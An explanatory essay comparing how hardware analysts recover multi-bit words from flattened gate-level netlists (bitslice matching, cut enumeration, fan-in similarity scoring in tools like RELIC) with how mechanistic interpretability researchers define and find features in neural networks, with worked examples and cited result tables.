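# Recovering words from gate-level circuits and features from neural networks: is it the same problem?

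## What are a word, a neuron and a feature?

Reverse engineering means recovering a design from a finished product. To reverse engineer a chip, analysts photograph its layers or read out its configuration file, list its parts and their connections, and then try to work out what the parts do together. Since 2020, some machine-learning researchers have also described their work as reverse engineering. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, examines the internal computation of trained neural networks (the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers) and relates it to the networks' behaviour. Both groups face a very large number of very small units, with no record of which ones belong together.

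On a chip, binary digits belong together in a definite sense when they make up one of the whole numbers the designer worked with. The chip handles each digit separately, and the analyst tries to recover the numbers. It is less clear whether a neural network contains anything similar, and researchers disagree even about the terms.

### Gates, wires and words

A digital chip computes with bits, which are either 0 or 1. A gate takes one or more bits and outputs one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one of them is, and an XOR gate when the two differ. Gates have no memory, so the chip stores bits in flip-flops. Each flip-flop holds one bit and replaces it with the bit at its input when the chip's clock ticks.

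A netlist lists all the gates and storage elements in a circuit and the wires between them. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a directed graph, with the gates as points and the wires as arrows. People in the field also call it a "sea of gates", and *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, repeats the phrase to convey scale and disorder.

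Designers rarely think at this level. They think in words. A word is an ordered group of wires or flip-flops that together carry one multi-bit value, and a register is a group of flip-flops that stores one word. If the bits of an n-bit word are b_0, b_1 and so on up to b_(n−1), its value as an ordinary non-negative integer is

value = Σ 2^i · b_i, for i from 0 to n − 1.

The eight bits 00001101, with b_0 on the right, therefore stand for 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. The order of the wires matters as much as which wires are in the word. The same eight wires in reverse order give 10110000, which is 176, and eight wires can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

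Synthesis is the automatic translation of a designer's text into gates. Suppose the designer declares a and b as 8-bit numbers and writes "sum = a + b". The simplest translation copies addition on paper. At each position i three bits arrive, one from a, one from b and a carry c_i from the position below, and the gates there produce a sum bit and a new carry:

s_i = a_i XOR b_i XOR c_i

c_(i+1) = (a_i AND b_i) OR (c_i AND (a_i XOR b_i))

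That takes two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate per position, or about forty gates for eight positions before the synthesis tool simplifies anything. To add 13 and 6, positions 0 and 1 each output 1 and carry nothing. Position 2 receives two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries a 1. Position 3 receives a 1, a 0 and the carry, so it also outputs 0 and carries a 1, which position 4 outputs. The result is 10011, or 19. No single gate handles 13, 6 or 19. According to *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023), synthesis usually implements word-level operations by repeating one small function (a bitslice) for each bit, because this is the most efficient way.

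The gates still add correctly, but the source code they came from is gone. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) lists what an analyst loses. The netlist is "flattened", meaning that it has no module boundaries, and it doesn't show which gates belong to one operation or what order the bits run in. Data types are also lost, so the same wires carrying 11110011 could represent 243 as a plain integer or −13 in the usual signed format. Registers become separate flip-flops with no label to connect them. The synthesis tool also merges logic across the old boundaries and duplicates sub-circuits whose output has to reach many places, so two similar lines of source code can produce very different arrangements of gates.

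The connections between gates remain. A wire's fan-in cone is the logic found by tracing backwards from the wire through the gates until every path ends at a flip-flop or an input of the chip. In the adder, the cone of s_0 reaches back to two bits, a_0 and b_0, while the cone of s_7 reaches back to all sixteen. This strongly suggests that s_7 is the top bit, even though it isn't labelled.

Klix and colleagues recovered the netlist of a configurable chip that controls the iPhone 7's vibration motor. They found 1,342 flip-flops in it and eventually sorted them into 118 registers. There are about 10^25 ways to pick an ordered group of eight from 1,342 flip-flops, so the wiring has to rule out a great many candidates. The team had no original design to check the groups against, but a Python script they wrote from the recovered structures reproduced the outputs they had recorded from the phone,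 which is fairly good indirect evidence that the groups are right.

Some bits in a chip aren't part of any number. They belong to the control logic, which determines what happens to the data and when, through control signals that affect many bits at once. Azriel and colleagues describe the data-carrying part of a circuit as structured and word-wide, and the control part as seemingly random logic that makes up few of the gates but probably holds more of the information. An analyst who has recovered every word therefore still has to work out the control logic to understand the chip.

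### Neurons and directions

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer takes in a vector x and computes

h = f(Wx + b),

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Training fixes W and b. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's activation for the input at hand. Given inputs 1 and 2 and no offset, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 arrives at −1.5, so its activation is 0; a neighbour with weights 1 and 0.5 arrives at 2 and stays there. The layer's activations are then (0, 2), a point in a plane. A layer of 4,000 neurons gives a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, the activation space.

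A wire in a chip carries 0 or 1, whereas a neuron's activation can take a range of values, so a single neuron might represent a quantity that requires eight wires in a chip. We therefore can't assume that neurons relate to features as bits relate to words.

A direction is a vector v in activation space. The reading of a layer along v is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of v. For the activations (0, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1.6. A neuron is the special case in which v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Researchers began studying other directions because some turned out to be meaningful. In word embeddings, which represent each word of a language (not of a chip) by a vector, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this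 example to motivate the idea that directions can have meaning. It calls a representation linear if each feature f has its own direction W_f and the activation vector is the sum x_f1·W_f1 + x_f2·W_f2 + …, where each x gives the strength of one feature. The features may be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues also explain when it makes sense to study single neurons. If we apply any invertible linear map M to a word embedding, and the inverse of M to the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before. Every coordinate has changed, so the individual coordinates cannot have had a special meaning. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. They then say that the model has a privileged basis there, and they usually keep the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a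 basis. People who analyse a netlist don't have to consider whether the real bit is 0.6 of one wire plus 0.8 of another.

### What counts as a feature

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" but do not agree on what it means, partly because the term is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The paper calls the component the vehicle and the property the content. Researchers also differ on which components count as features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit (here a sub-network that accounts for some behaviour), and the only thing it finds they share is that they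 are internal units on which a researcher can intervene.

The ambiguity is easy to cure. It is simplest to keep "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and "direction" for the vector that carries it. A harder disagreement remains over which properties qualify. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay of June 2022, goes through several candidates:

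- A feature is a meaningful property, one that a person can put into words, which the network encodes as a direction. Neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves or to cars fit well. Olah's complaint is that this rules out any feature that humans do not understand.
- A feature is any function of the input. This makes no reference to humans, but a detector for "car or cat" then counts just as much as a detector for cars, and Olah wants a definition that separates the two.
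- Features are the independent units into which a representation decomposes. Olah prefers this one and concedes that it is fuzzy.
- A feature is whatever the network would ideally give a neuron of its own, if it had enough neurons.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the last of these definitions in mind, though they warn against settling on any definition too early. It suits their experiments because they invent the features themselves and so know which ones a larger network would hold. It is awkward for a network trained on real text, because it defines that network's features in terms of another network that does not exist.

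There is no such dispute in circuit reverse engineering. A word is whatever the designer declared as a word, and an analyst can look it up if the source text survives. Neural networks have no equivalent source text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

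### One problem in two settings

The two tasks can nonetheless take the same form. The small units, whether bits or activations, have states u_1, …, u_N. A candidate variable is a rule g that computes one quantity from some of these states. The aggregation problem is to find rules that meet two conditions. The rest of the computation must depend on the units only, or almost only, through the quantities the rules compute, and each later step must become short to describe in terms of those quantities.

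In a circuit, the rule is g(u) = Σ 2^i · u_w(i), where w(i) is the wire that holds bit i. In a network with linear representations, it is g(u) = Σ v_j · u_j, where v is a direction. Both are weighted sums. The circuit's weights are powers of two on a few wires and zero on the rest, and a wire normally belongs to one word. The network's weights can be any real numbers, and one neuron may contribute to many features at once (superposition). For networks, the linear form is also an assumption. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's terminology, notes evidence that concepts can combine nonlinearly.

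The demand for short descriptions is the main thing that rules out arbitrary groups of wires and arbitrary mixtures of features. Any eight wires have a value under the formula, just as any mixture of features is a function of the input. With the right groups, "sum = a + b" describes all forty gates of the adder. But if a group takes four wires from a and four from b, no simple law connects its value to anything that happens later. If the later layers treat cars and cats differently, the car-or-cat detector fails as a feature for much the same reason.

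### Where the comparison comes from

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of a network's internals from methods that highlight which pixels of an image matter. They trace the first explicit definition to a 2021 paper by Elhage and others, which compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Olah's 2022 essay develops that comparison in a table of parallels. The first two columns below are his, and the third extends the parallels to circuits.

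| Compiled program | Neural network | Netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters | Gates and their wiring |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Fixed behaviour of gates, flip-flops and clock |
| Contents of memory | Activations | Bits on wires and in flip-flops |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Word |

Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by surveying its behaviour, because the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Programmers have the same difficulty with software, but they can study the code, which is a finite description. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but a weight means nothing until one knows what the activations it connects represent, just as "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. An interpretability researcher therefore has to divide activations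 into parts that make sense separately, as a reverse engineer divides memory into variables. Olah calls this arguably the central task. He ranks it above finding modules, because a program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but far easier than one whose memory did not divide into coherent variables. He makes an exception for some networks, such as attention-only transformers, where linearity lets the analyst describe everything in terms of inputs and outputs.

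Software is probably the easier case, though. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, and Olah notes that this encourages keeping related bits together. Much of the grouping is therefore visible in a disassembled program's instructions. A flattened netlist shows far less of it, apart from a few ready-made blocks, such as memories and multipliers, whose connections are already word-wide. When it comes to grouping small units into variables, neural networks seem more like chips than software.

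Two searches, one of a preprint archive and one of the open web, found no published work that develops this comparison in detail, which is weak evidence that none exists. Related work includes *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes on the website of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. It compares working habits, such as how experts make educated guesses at a higher level and look closely only at the details that matter. Karadağ and colleagues describe how chip analysts use neural networks as tools to sort gates. The closest work in substance is *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), whose experiments use small networks with logic gates such as AND and XOR as targets. It matches neurons to the steps of a Boolean formula and finds more than one valid match for a single network.

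## How do repeated one-bit functions reveal a word?

Synthesis usually repeats a bitslice for every bit of a word-wide operation. If an analyst finds the copies and sees how they connect, the wires that enter and leave them are good candidates for words. People did this by eye before anyone automated it. *ISCAS High-Level Models* presents the results of one such effort, which Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes had described in a 1999 journal article. They divided the gates of each circuit in a popular 1985 benchmark set into standard blocks with known functions. According to Azriel and colleagues, they recognised parts from manufacturers' databooks, searched for more instances of sub-circuits they had already identified, and traced shared control signals and buses outwards from known parts. They also used the original wire names, which the benchmark files had kept. Azriel and colleagues think such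 methods suffice for small, custom-built circuits but not for synthesised chips with millions of gates.

Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues first described the automatic version in 2013, in a short conference paper, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*. Their longer journal paper, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, followed that December. They present their method as a generalisation of Hansen's search for repeated blocks. Their program finds every wire that computes a given one-bit function, then groups those wires by how they connect.

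### Finding the copies

Without marked boundaries, an analyst tracing backwards from a wire could stop after one gate or after five. Each choice describes the wire as a different function, whose inputs are the wires where the analyst stopped. The program tries every stopping point within a limit.

Each stopping point is a cut. A cut of a wire is a set of wires in its fan-in cone whose values fully determine it, and a cut is k-feasible if it contains at most k wires. Chatterjee, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Factor Cuts*, a 2006 paper on synthesis, give the standard recursion. If Φ(n) is the set of k-feasible cuts of wire n, and n comes from a gate with inputs n1 and n2, then

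Φ(n) = {{n}} ∪ {u ∪ v : u ∈ Φ(n1), v ∈ Φ(n2), |u ∪ v| ≤ k}.

The program merges each cut of one input with each cut of the other and keeps the result if it isn't too big. It also keeps the trivial cut, which is the wire itself. A wire with no gate behind it has only the trivial cut, so the program can start from those wires and work forwards through the netlist.

Subramanyan and colleagues set k to six and found an average of 15 to 35 cuts per gate. Limiting k keeps the computation manageable. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the number of cuts of size k in a network of n nodes can grow as n^k, and that plain enumeration becomes impractical beyond six or seven inputs. One of their test circuits, a multiplier with 2,369 nodes, has 279,197 cuts at k = 6. At k = 9 they counted over 3.2 million, which is an underestimate because they counted at most 2,000 cuts per node and 44% of the nodes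 had more. Six inputs are enough for most common bitslices. A full adder (one position of the addition described earlier), for example, needs only three.

Cut enumeration comes from synthesis, where tools use it to choose which ready-made cells should implement a piece of logic. The analyst applies the same technique to the circuit that synthesis produced.

Each cut gives a Boolean function with at most six inputs, so its truth table has at most 64 rows. The program then groups functions that are equal up to the order of their inputs. For instance, (a AND b) OR c and (b AND c) OR a have different truth tables, but swapping a and c turns one into the other. One simple way to group such functions is to write out each function's truth table for every order of its inputs (720 orders for six inputs) and use the numerically smallest table as the name of the class. Some classes match an entry in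 a library of known slices, such as a one-bit adder. The test requires an exact match, and two neurons trained from random starting weights would almost never pass a test like it, even if they did much the same job.

### A four-bit multiplexer in full

A 2:1 multiplexer passes on one of two words, depending on a select signal s. Each output bit is

y_i = (s AND a_i) OR (NOT s AND b_i).

Suppose that a flat netlist contains a four-bit one, and that its wires have arbitrary numbers. Wires w1 to w9 come from elsewhere in the chip, and these thirteen gates follow:

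- w10 = w2 AND w5
- w11 = w1 AND w12
- w12 = NOT w5
- w13 = w4 AND w5
- w14 = w3 AND w12
- w15 = w5 AND w9
- w16 = w5 AND w7
- w17 = w6 AND w12
- w18 = w8 AND w12
- w19 = w13 OR w17
- w20 = w11 OR w15
- w21 = w10 OR w18
- w22 = w14 OR w16

w21, for example, has two inputs, w10 and w18. The cuts of w10 are {w10} and {w2, w5}, and the cuts of w18 are {w18}, {w8, w12} and {w5, w8}. The last is a cut because w12 is w5 inverted. Combining each cut of w10 with each cut of w18 gives six unions. One of them, {w2, w5, w8, w12}, is redundant because w2, w5 and w8 already determine w21. Removing it and adding the trivial cut {w21} gives w21 six cuts.

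| Cut of w21 | w21 as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
| w21 | w21 |
| w10, w18 | w10 OR w18 |
| w8, w10, w12 | w10 OR (w8 AND w12) |
| w5, w8, w10 | w10 OR (w8 AND NOT w5) |
| w2, w5, w18 | w18 OR (w2 AND w5) |
| w2, w5, w8 | (w5 AND w2) OR (NOT w5 AND w8) |

The function in the bottom row is the multiplexer slice. The rows for {w8, w10, w12} and {w2, w5, w18} fall into one class because both have the form (a AND b) OR c. A synthesis tool could have built the slice from three NAND gates (AND gates with inverted outputs) and the inverter. The wires in the middle would carry different values, but w21 would be the same function of w2, w5 and w8, so the match would still succeed. A search for a fixed arrangement of gates would miss the NAND version.

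The program does the same for every other wire and finds three more that match the multiplexer slice. Any reordering of the inputs changes this function, so the match also determines which wire is the select and which data wire each select value chooses.

| Output | Select | Passed on when select is 1 | Passed on when select is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w19 | w5 | w4 | w6 |
| w20 | w5 | w9 | w1 |
| w21 | w5 | w2 | w8 |
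| w22 | w5 | w7 | w3 |

The program's shared-signal rule puts slices of the same class into one module if they have a common input signal. All four slices have w5 as their select, so they form one four-bit multiplexer. Reading down the table's columns gives one input word of w2, w4, w7 and w9, another of w1, w3, w6 and w8, and an output word of w19 to w22. A single statement, "if s then a, else b", now describes all thirteen gates.

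We still don't know the order of the bits. We know that w4, w6 and w19 hold the same position in their words, but a multiplexer treats all positions alike, so any of the 24 possible orders fits the gates equally well. Subramanyan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their analysis of registers and memories. They could sometimes recover the order by word propagation, which carries the order of one word through gates to another, but this requires a word whose order is already known.

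### Carry chains and the order of the bits

Adders can supply one. The carry out of each position in an adder is 1 when at least two of its three inputs are, which gives

c_(i+1) = (a_i AND b_i) OR (b_i AND c_i) OR (c_i AND a_i).

The carry formula in the previous section used an XOR gate, but it has the same truth table, so it falls into the same class. In a four-bit adder with a carry input, four wires match this function. They have no input in common, so the shared-signal rule cannot group them. The program instead applies a chain rule, which joins slices of the same class when the output of one is an input of another. Here c_1 feeds the slice that produces c_2, c_2 feeds the slice that produces c_3, and so on. Each sum bit is the wire that equals the XOR of the three inputs to one carry slice.

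The direction of the carry chain gives the order of the bits. The slice that receives no carry from another slice is position 0, and its carry goes to position 1, and so on. Swapping a_2 with b_2 doesn't change the sum, though, so the adder's gates show which two bits enter each position but not which one belongs to a. With four positions, there are eight ways to divide the input bits between the operands. The multiplexer separates its two input words but leaves their bits unordered. If the same wires pass through both circuits, the analyst can combine the evidence.

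The ends of a chain can differ from the rest. If the adder has no carry input, synthesis will normally simplify position 0 to a single AND gate. This gate no longer matches the other positions, so the chain of repeated copies misses the lowest bit. Other operations also form chains or trees. A parity check, for example, combines many bits by repeated XOR.

Both rules work even if the program can't name the function. If many copies of an unknown slice share a signal, the program can still output them as a candidate module for the analyst to interpret. This is useful because a custom chip is likely to contain operations that no library lists.

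### Overlapping answers

The program usually reports too many modules. In the multiplexer example, w10, w13, w15 and w16 are all AND gates with w5 as an input, so the shared-signal rule also groups them as a four-bit "gating function", a block that either passes a word on or replaces it with zeros. It groups w11, w14, w17 and w18 as another, controlled by w12. Both descriptions are correct, but they reuse gates that are already part of the multiplexer. On larger circuits the program produces tens of thousands of candidate modules, too many for a person to sort through.

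The conference paper took a simple approach. The program deleted any module that lay entirely inside another and left the other conflicts to the analyst. For the journal version, Subramanyan and colleagues turned the choice into an integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, linear constraints and a linear objective. Each candidate module i gets a variable x_i, equal to 1 if the module stays in the output and 0 if it goes. For every gate that lies in several candidates, the sum of their variables must be at most 1. If S_i is the number of gates in module i, the solver then

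maximises Σ x_i · S_i.

In the example, let m stand for the multiplexer and g and h for the two gating functions. The solver maximises 13m + 4g + 4h, subject to m + g ≤ 1 and m + h ≤ 1. The multiplexer covers thirteen gates and the gating functions together cover eight, so the solver keeps the multiplexer. Another version of the program fixes a coverage target and minimises the number of modules, on the theory that a shorter list is easier for an analyst to read.

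All-or-nothing choices can be wasteful. The shared-signal rule is greedy and collects every slice it can, so it may gather slices that have nothing to do with one another except their select. Subramanyan and colleagues give the example of a five-bit multiplexer in which two slices also belong to a memory. The basic program has to drop either the whole multiplexer or the whole memory. Their improved "sliceable" program gives each slice j of module i its own variable x_ij, plus a variable x_i0 for gates that several slices share, such as the inverter on the select line. The constraints are

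x_i0 ≥ x_ij for every slice j, and Σ x_ij ≥ 2 · x_i0, with the sum over all slices.

The first keeps the shared gates whenever any slice stays, and the second rules out one-bit modules. The solver can then keep three slices of the multiplexer and the entire memory. Subramanyan and colleagues found that this raised coverage of an on-chip router from 52.5% to 64.3% of its gates, and the number of modules from 52 to 98. The gain in coverage was smaller on most of their other circuits.

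The solver favours descriptions that cover more gates, regardless of what the designer wrote. For example, the logic that reads a memory consists of multiplexers, so the solver labels it as multiplexers or as part of a memory depending on which description covers more gates. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it can hide important components. Subramanyan and colleagues planted a malicious circuit in the netlist of a voting machine, where a secret sequence of seven key presses diverts all later votes to a chosen candidate. The circuit recognises the key presses using decoders, which switch on one of several outputs according to the number at their input. Before overlap resolution, their program found 73 decoders in the altered machine and 41 in the original. After resolution, it found 12 and 11, so they published the results from both before and after.

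### How much of a chip the method covers

The main tests used eight netlists, which the group synthesised themselves. Coverage is the share of gates inside at least one inferred module.

| Netlist | Gates | Covered before overlap resolution | Covered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 896 | 65% | 64% |
| eVoter (voting machine) | 1,360 | 53% | 45% |
| Open8 (processor) | 1,807 | 70% | 62% |
| cpu8080 (processor) | 2,258 | 64% | 61% |
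| ae18 (processor) | 3,466 | 69% | 65% |
| MIPS16 (processor) | 6,986 | 94% | 93% |
| oc8051 (microcontroller) | 8,164 | 79% | 76% |
| RISC FPU (floating-point unit) | 14,291 | 78% | 73% |

The figures come from the journal paper and are for the whole set of algorithms, including separate searches for memories, counters and shift registers. The bitslice method alone would cover less. No netlist took much more than three minutes.

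The two papers report quite different numbers of components for the RISC FPU. The text of the conference paper gives 129 adders and subtractors, 185 decoders and 210 multiplexers, while the journal paper gives 37, 59 and 140. Overlap resolution seems to explain most of the difference. Before that step, the journal paper's program found 130 adders and subtractors, nearly the same as the conference paper, along with 843 decoders and 2,887 multiplexers. The conference version deleted only modules that lay fully inside others, which would explain why its decoder and multiplexer counts fall between the journal's counts before and after overlap resolution. The algorithms also changed between the papers, so the match isn't exact. The journal's final counts are the better guide to what the chip contains because each gate belongs to at most one counted component.

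Subramanyan and colleagues also tested a much larger, commercial-scale system-on-chip, a single chip that combines several processors and controllers. They call it BigSoC to keep its identity confidential. Its netlist had 375,090 combinational elements (gates and other parts without memory), and more than half were delays, buffers and pairs of inverters that cancel out, presumably there for electrical reasons. These parts compute nothing, but they made the program find many versions of the same module with slightly different boundaries. Removing them left 168,730 elements. The algorithms for counters and shift registers still ran out of time on the full netlist, so the group also divided it into seven cores. The datasheet listed the cores, and each had its own reset input, so the group could assign flip-flops to cores by tracing the resets.

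The inferred modules covered 68% of the gates left after simplification, and between 62% and 88% in the individual cores. The highest coverage was in the core that drives a display, where over 12,000 of the 19,422 gates form a single structure for reading out the picture. The group knew such a structure had to be there and wrote an algorithm specifically to find it. That structure accounts for about 7 of the 68 percentage points. The remaining 61 or so are still impressive for a netlist of this size, and the group believed that nobody had done this before.

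However, coverage is a weak measure of whether the words are right. The program checks that a module computes the function named in its label, which is strong evidence about the function. It doesn't check that the bits in a group belonged together in the source code, and the published results don't include a count of how many did. Of the 78 modules that remain in the voting machine, 44 are gating functions, and any two AND gates with a common input can be labelled as a small gating function. Some of these are probably real words, but others may be unrelated bits that depend on the same signal. The conference paper reports 758 initial words for the RISC FPU, but not how many the designer would have recognised.

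### Logic without copies

The voting machine has the lowest coverage in the table, and Subramanyan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on their small netlists to irregular control logic. For example, a controller might have the states "idle", "load", "run" and "done" and store the current state in two flip-flops. The next value of each flip-flop depends on the conditions for moving between states, and there is no reason for the two formulas to be the same. The program can list the cuts and work out the functions as easily as for an adder, but a class with only one wire leaves it nothing to group. A larger library would not help much, because the next chip's controller will use different formulas.

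The group concentrated on the data-carrying part of the chip, partly because they expect malicious logic to appear there as counters, decoders or multiplexers. An incomplete list of modules may be enough to find such logic, as in the voting machine, where one of the new modules was a multiplexer that chose between the voter's button and a stored value. An incomplete list is less likely to be enough for someone who wants to understand the whole chip. Azriel and colleagues warn that measuring success by the number of gates can be misleading, because a tool can score well by finding only the regular structures.

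Grouping repeated slices also misses some regular logic. Circuits that test whether one number is less than another contain repeated slices, but these connect in a pattern that fits neither grouping rule. The arithmetic unit of the oc8051 adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on several control signals. Subramanyan and colleagues could not find it from its slices, so they started from words they already had and tested the logic between them. Optimisation during synthesis can also leave the bits of one word with slightly different logic, as happens at the bottom of the carry chain. An exact match then fails, although the fan-in cones of the wires may still be very similar.

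## How does the logic feeding each wire show which wires belong together?

Other programs compare the fan-in cones of wires with each other instead of looking for exact copies of one function, and many tolerate small differences. According to Karadağ and colleagues, many such methods assume that every bit of a word goes through the same computation, so the logic around each bit should have a similar structure. This similarity is likely because synthesis usually repeats one bitslice for every bit.

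The assumption works best close to the wire. In the eight-bit adder described earlier, the whole cone of s_7 is much larger than that of s_1, but each bit is produced by an identical pair of XOR gates. Programs therefore compare only the last few gates before each wire. Some words break the assumption even there. For example, a network chip may compute a cyclic redundancy check, a checksum in which each bit can be the XOR of a different set of message bits, so its bits need not have matching cones at all.

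### Sorting wires by shape

*WordRev* (Li, Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, 2013) describes an early program of this kind, which was tested on several open-source designs and a system-on-chip of about 400,000 cells. Comparing every pair of wires on a chip of that size would be slow, since 400,000 wires make about 80 billion pairs. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) summarises how WordRev avoids this.

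The program starts with "shape hashing", which gives each wire a short code based on the arrangement of gates behind it. For each output of the multiplexer in the previous section, the code could stand for "an OR of two ANDs, one of which has an inverted input". The program only needs to compare wires with the same code. It uses k-feasible cuts to compare what their logic computes as well as how it is arranged, and groups wires that match into a candidate word. It then uses word propagation to check the candidates against each other. A user can also specify a sequence of word-level operations and have the program extract the gates that implement it.

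It is hard to tell how many of the words WordRev recovered were correct. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that WordRev's developers compared the recovered structures by hand across differently synthesised versions of a design. The overall structure stayed the same, but the number of words varied. Under one synthesis setting, WordRev propagated only four bits of some six-bit words, and its developers suspected that it was sensitive to how the synthesis tool optimises.

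### When one bit differs

A small example shows how a word can lose a bit. Suppose that a four-bit register takes its next value d from one of three sources. Two of them, x and y, are four bits wide. The third, z, is only three bits wide, so the designer pads it with a 0 at the top. Three select signals, s1, s2 and s3, choose the source. The lower three bits have the form

d_i = (s1 AND x_i) OR (s2 AND y_i) OR (s3 AND z_i), for i = 0, 1, 2.

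For the top bit, z_3 is always 0, so the synthesis tool deletes the last term:

d_3 = (s1 AND x_3) OR (s2 AND y_3).

Each of the lower bits has three AND gates feeding a three-input OR gate, while the top bit, d_3, has two AND gates feeding a two-input OR gate. The shape hash of d_3 therefore differs from those of the lower bits. Its function differs too, because it depends on four wires instead of six. An exact method therefore groups the lower bits into a three-bit word and leaves d_3 by itself.

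Tashjian and Davoodi address this kind of problem in *On using control signals for word-level identification in a gate-level netlist* (2015) by using partial similarity to look for relevant control signals. Modern chips have many control signals because design tools insert many of them automatically. In the example, all four cones contain the s1 and s2 terms, and the lower three also contain s3 AND z_i. All three extra terms contain the wire s3, so it is probably a control signal. Setting s3 to 0 and simplifying the gates removes the extra terms, and all four bits then have the form (s1 AND x_i) OR (s2 AND y_i).

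Each signal the program fixes removes some of the evidence that distinguishes one word from another. Fixing s2 as well, for example, would reduce each bit to s1 AND x_i, which looks like many other wires on a chip. So it makes sense that Tashjian and Davoodi use only a small subset of the control signals. They report identifying many words with high accuracy on benchmarks whose words were already known. They measured the percentage of whole words and fragments recovered, which Meade and colleagues consider potentially misleading. Meade and colleagues also say it is unclear whether this measure penalised the program for merging two words.

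### Scoring partial matches

A program can also replace the yes-or-no test with a score. Meade, Jin and colleagues, in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, do this in a tool called RELIC. It first rewrites every XOR gate in terms of AND, OR and inversion and merges neighbouring gates of the same type, so that trivial differences disappear. It then scores a pair of wires from 0 to 1 as follows:

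- If the last gates before the two wires have different types, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the program scores each input of one gate against each input of the other by the same procedure, one level further back.
- It keeps the pairs of inputs whose scores reach a threshold and finds the largest set of them in which no input appears twice.
- The score is the number of pairs in that set divided by the number of inputs of the larger gate.

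The recursion stops at a fixed depth, where the program divides the smaller number of inputs by the larger. In the example, d_0 and d_1 each have three AND gates that all pair off, so they score 3/3 = 1. Only two of d_0's AND gates find partners in d_3, so that pair scores 2/3. d_3 would stay in the word at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. A graded score like this is also closer to what we would need to compare neurons.

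Meade and colleagues built RELIC to find control logic. A flip-flop that holds one bit of a data word should resemble the flip-flops that hold the other bits, whereas one that holds part of a controller's state often resembles no others. RELIC therefore counts how many similar flip-flops each one has and flags those with few or none. On a version of the 8051 microcontroller with 578 flip-flops, it flagged 63, including all the intended control flip-flops, for an accuracy of 89.1%. Its accuracy was 95.3% on an RSA encryption chip and 100% on an AES encryption chip.

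The weak result was 79.6%, on a small serial-port chip (RS232) with 59 flip-flops. RELIC flagged about a third of them as control state, although only about a tenth hold it. This is probably because a chip with only 168 gates doesn't repeat its logic often enough for every data bit to have a match. Meade and colleagues instead blame the chip's two independent modules, whose flip-flops can look alike. But that would cause false matches, which should make RELIC flag too few flip-flops rather than too many.

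### The same function in different gates

Optimisation can also change the gates of a bit without changing what it computes. For example,

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) = a AND (b OR c).

The version on the left uses three gates and the one on the right uses two. If a synthesis tool leaves one bit of a word in the first form and rewrites another into the second, a direct comparison in RELIC gives the two bits a score of 0, because one ends in an OR gate and the other in an AND gate. The tool might do this if one bit has to arrive sooner than the rest or can share a gate with nearby logic.

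Sharing is especially common at the ends of a word. In *RELIC-FUN*, Geist, Meade and colleagues describe an adder whose lowest carry input comes from a processor's carry flag and whose highest carry output may return to the same flag. The synthesis tool may merge part of the adder with the logic around the flag to optimize the circuit. The lowest carry input is still data, but the logic around it then differs from the logic around every other carry, so a program that relies on structure may misclassify it as a control signal.

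RELIC-FUN compares functions instead of gate arrangements. It traces back from each flip-flop's input to a cut of about four wires. It then sorts the flip-flops into classes by function, ignoring input order, as a bitslice search does. To save time, it compares each flip-flop with only one member of each class. Small classes are likely to be control logic and large ones data. Unlike a bitslice search, RELIC-FUN keeps only the first suitable cut it finds, so the gate arrangement still affects the result somewhat.

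Geist and colleagues tested both programs on seven netlists, before and after a second round of optimisation with a different synthesis tool. They inspected the flagged signals by hand and counted how many had a clear control function. Four of the netlists had a substantial amount of control logic.

| Netlist | RELIC, original | RELIC-FUN, original | RELIC, reoptimised | RELIC-FUN, reoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
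| UART (serial port) | 28% of 29 | 33% of 24 | 50% of 8 | 50% of 6 |
| RSA | 67% of 3 | 27% of 11 | 0% of 4 | 100% of 3 |
| Ethernet controller | 25% of 8 | 56% of 48 | 60% of 5 | 65% of 23 |
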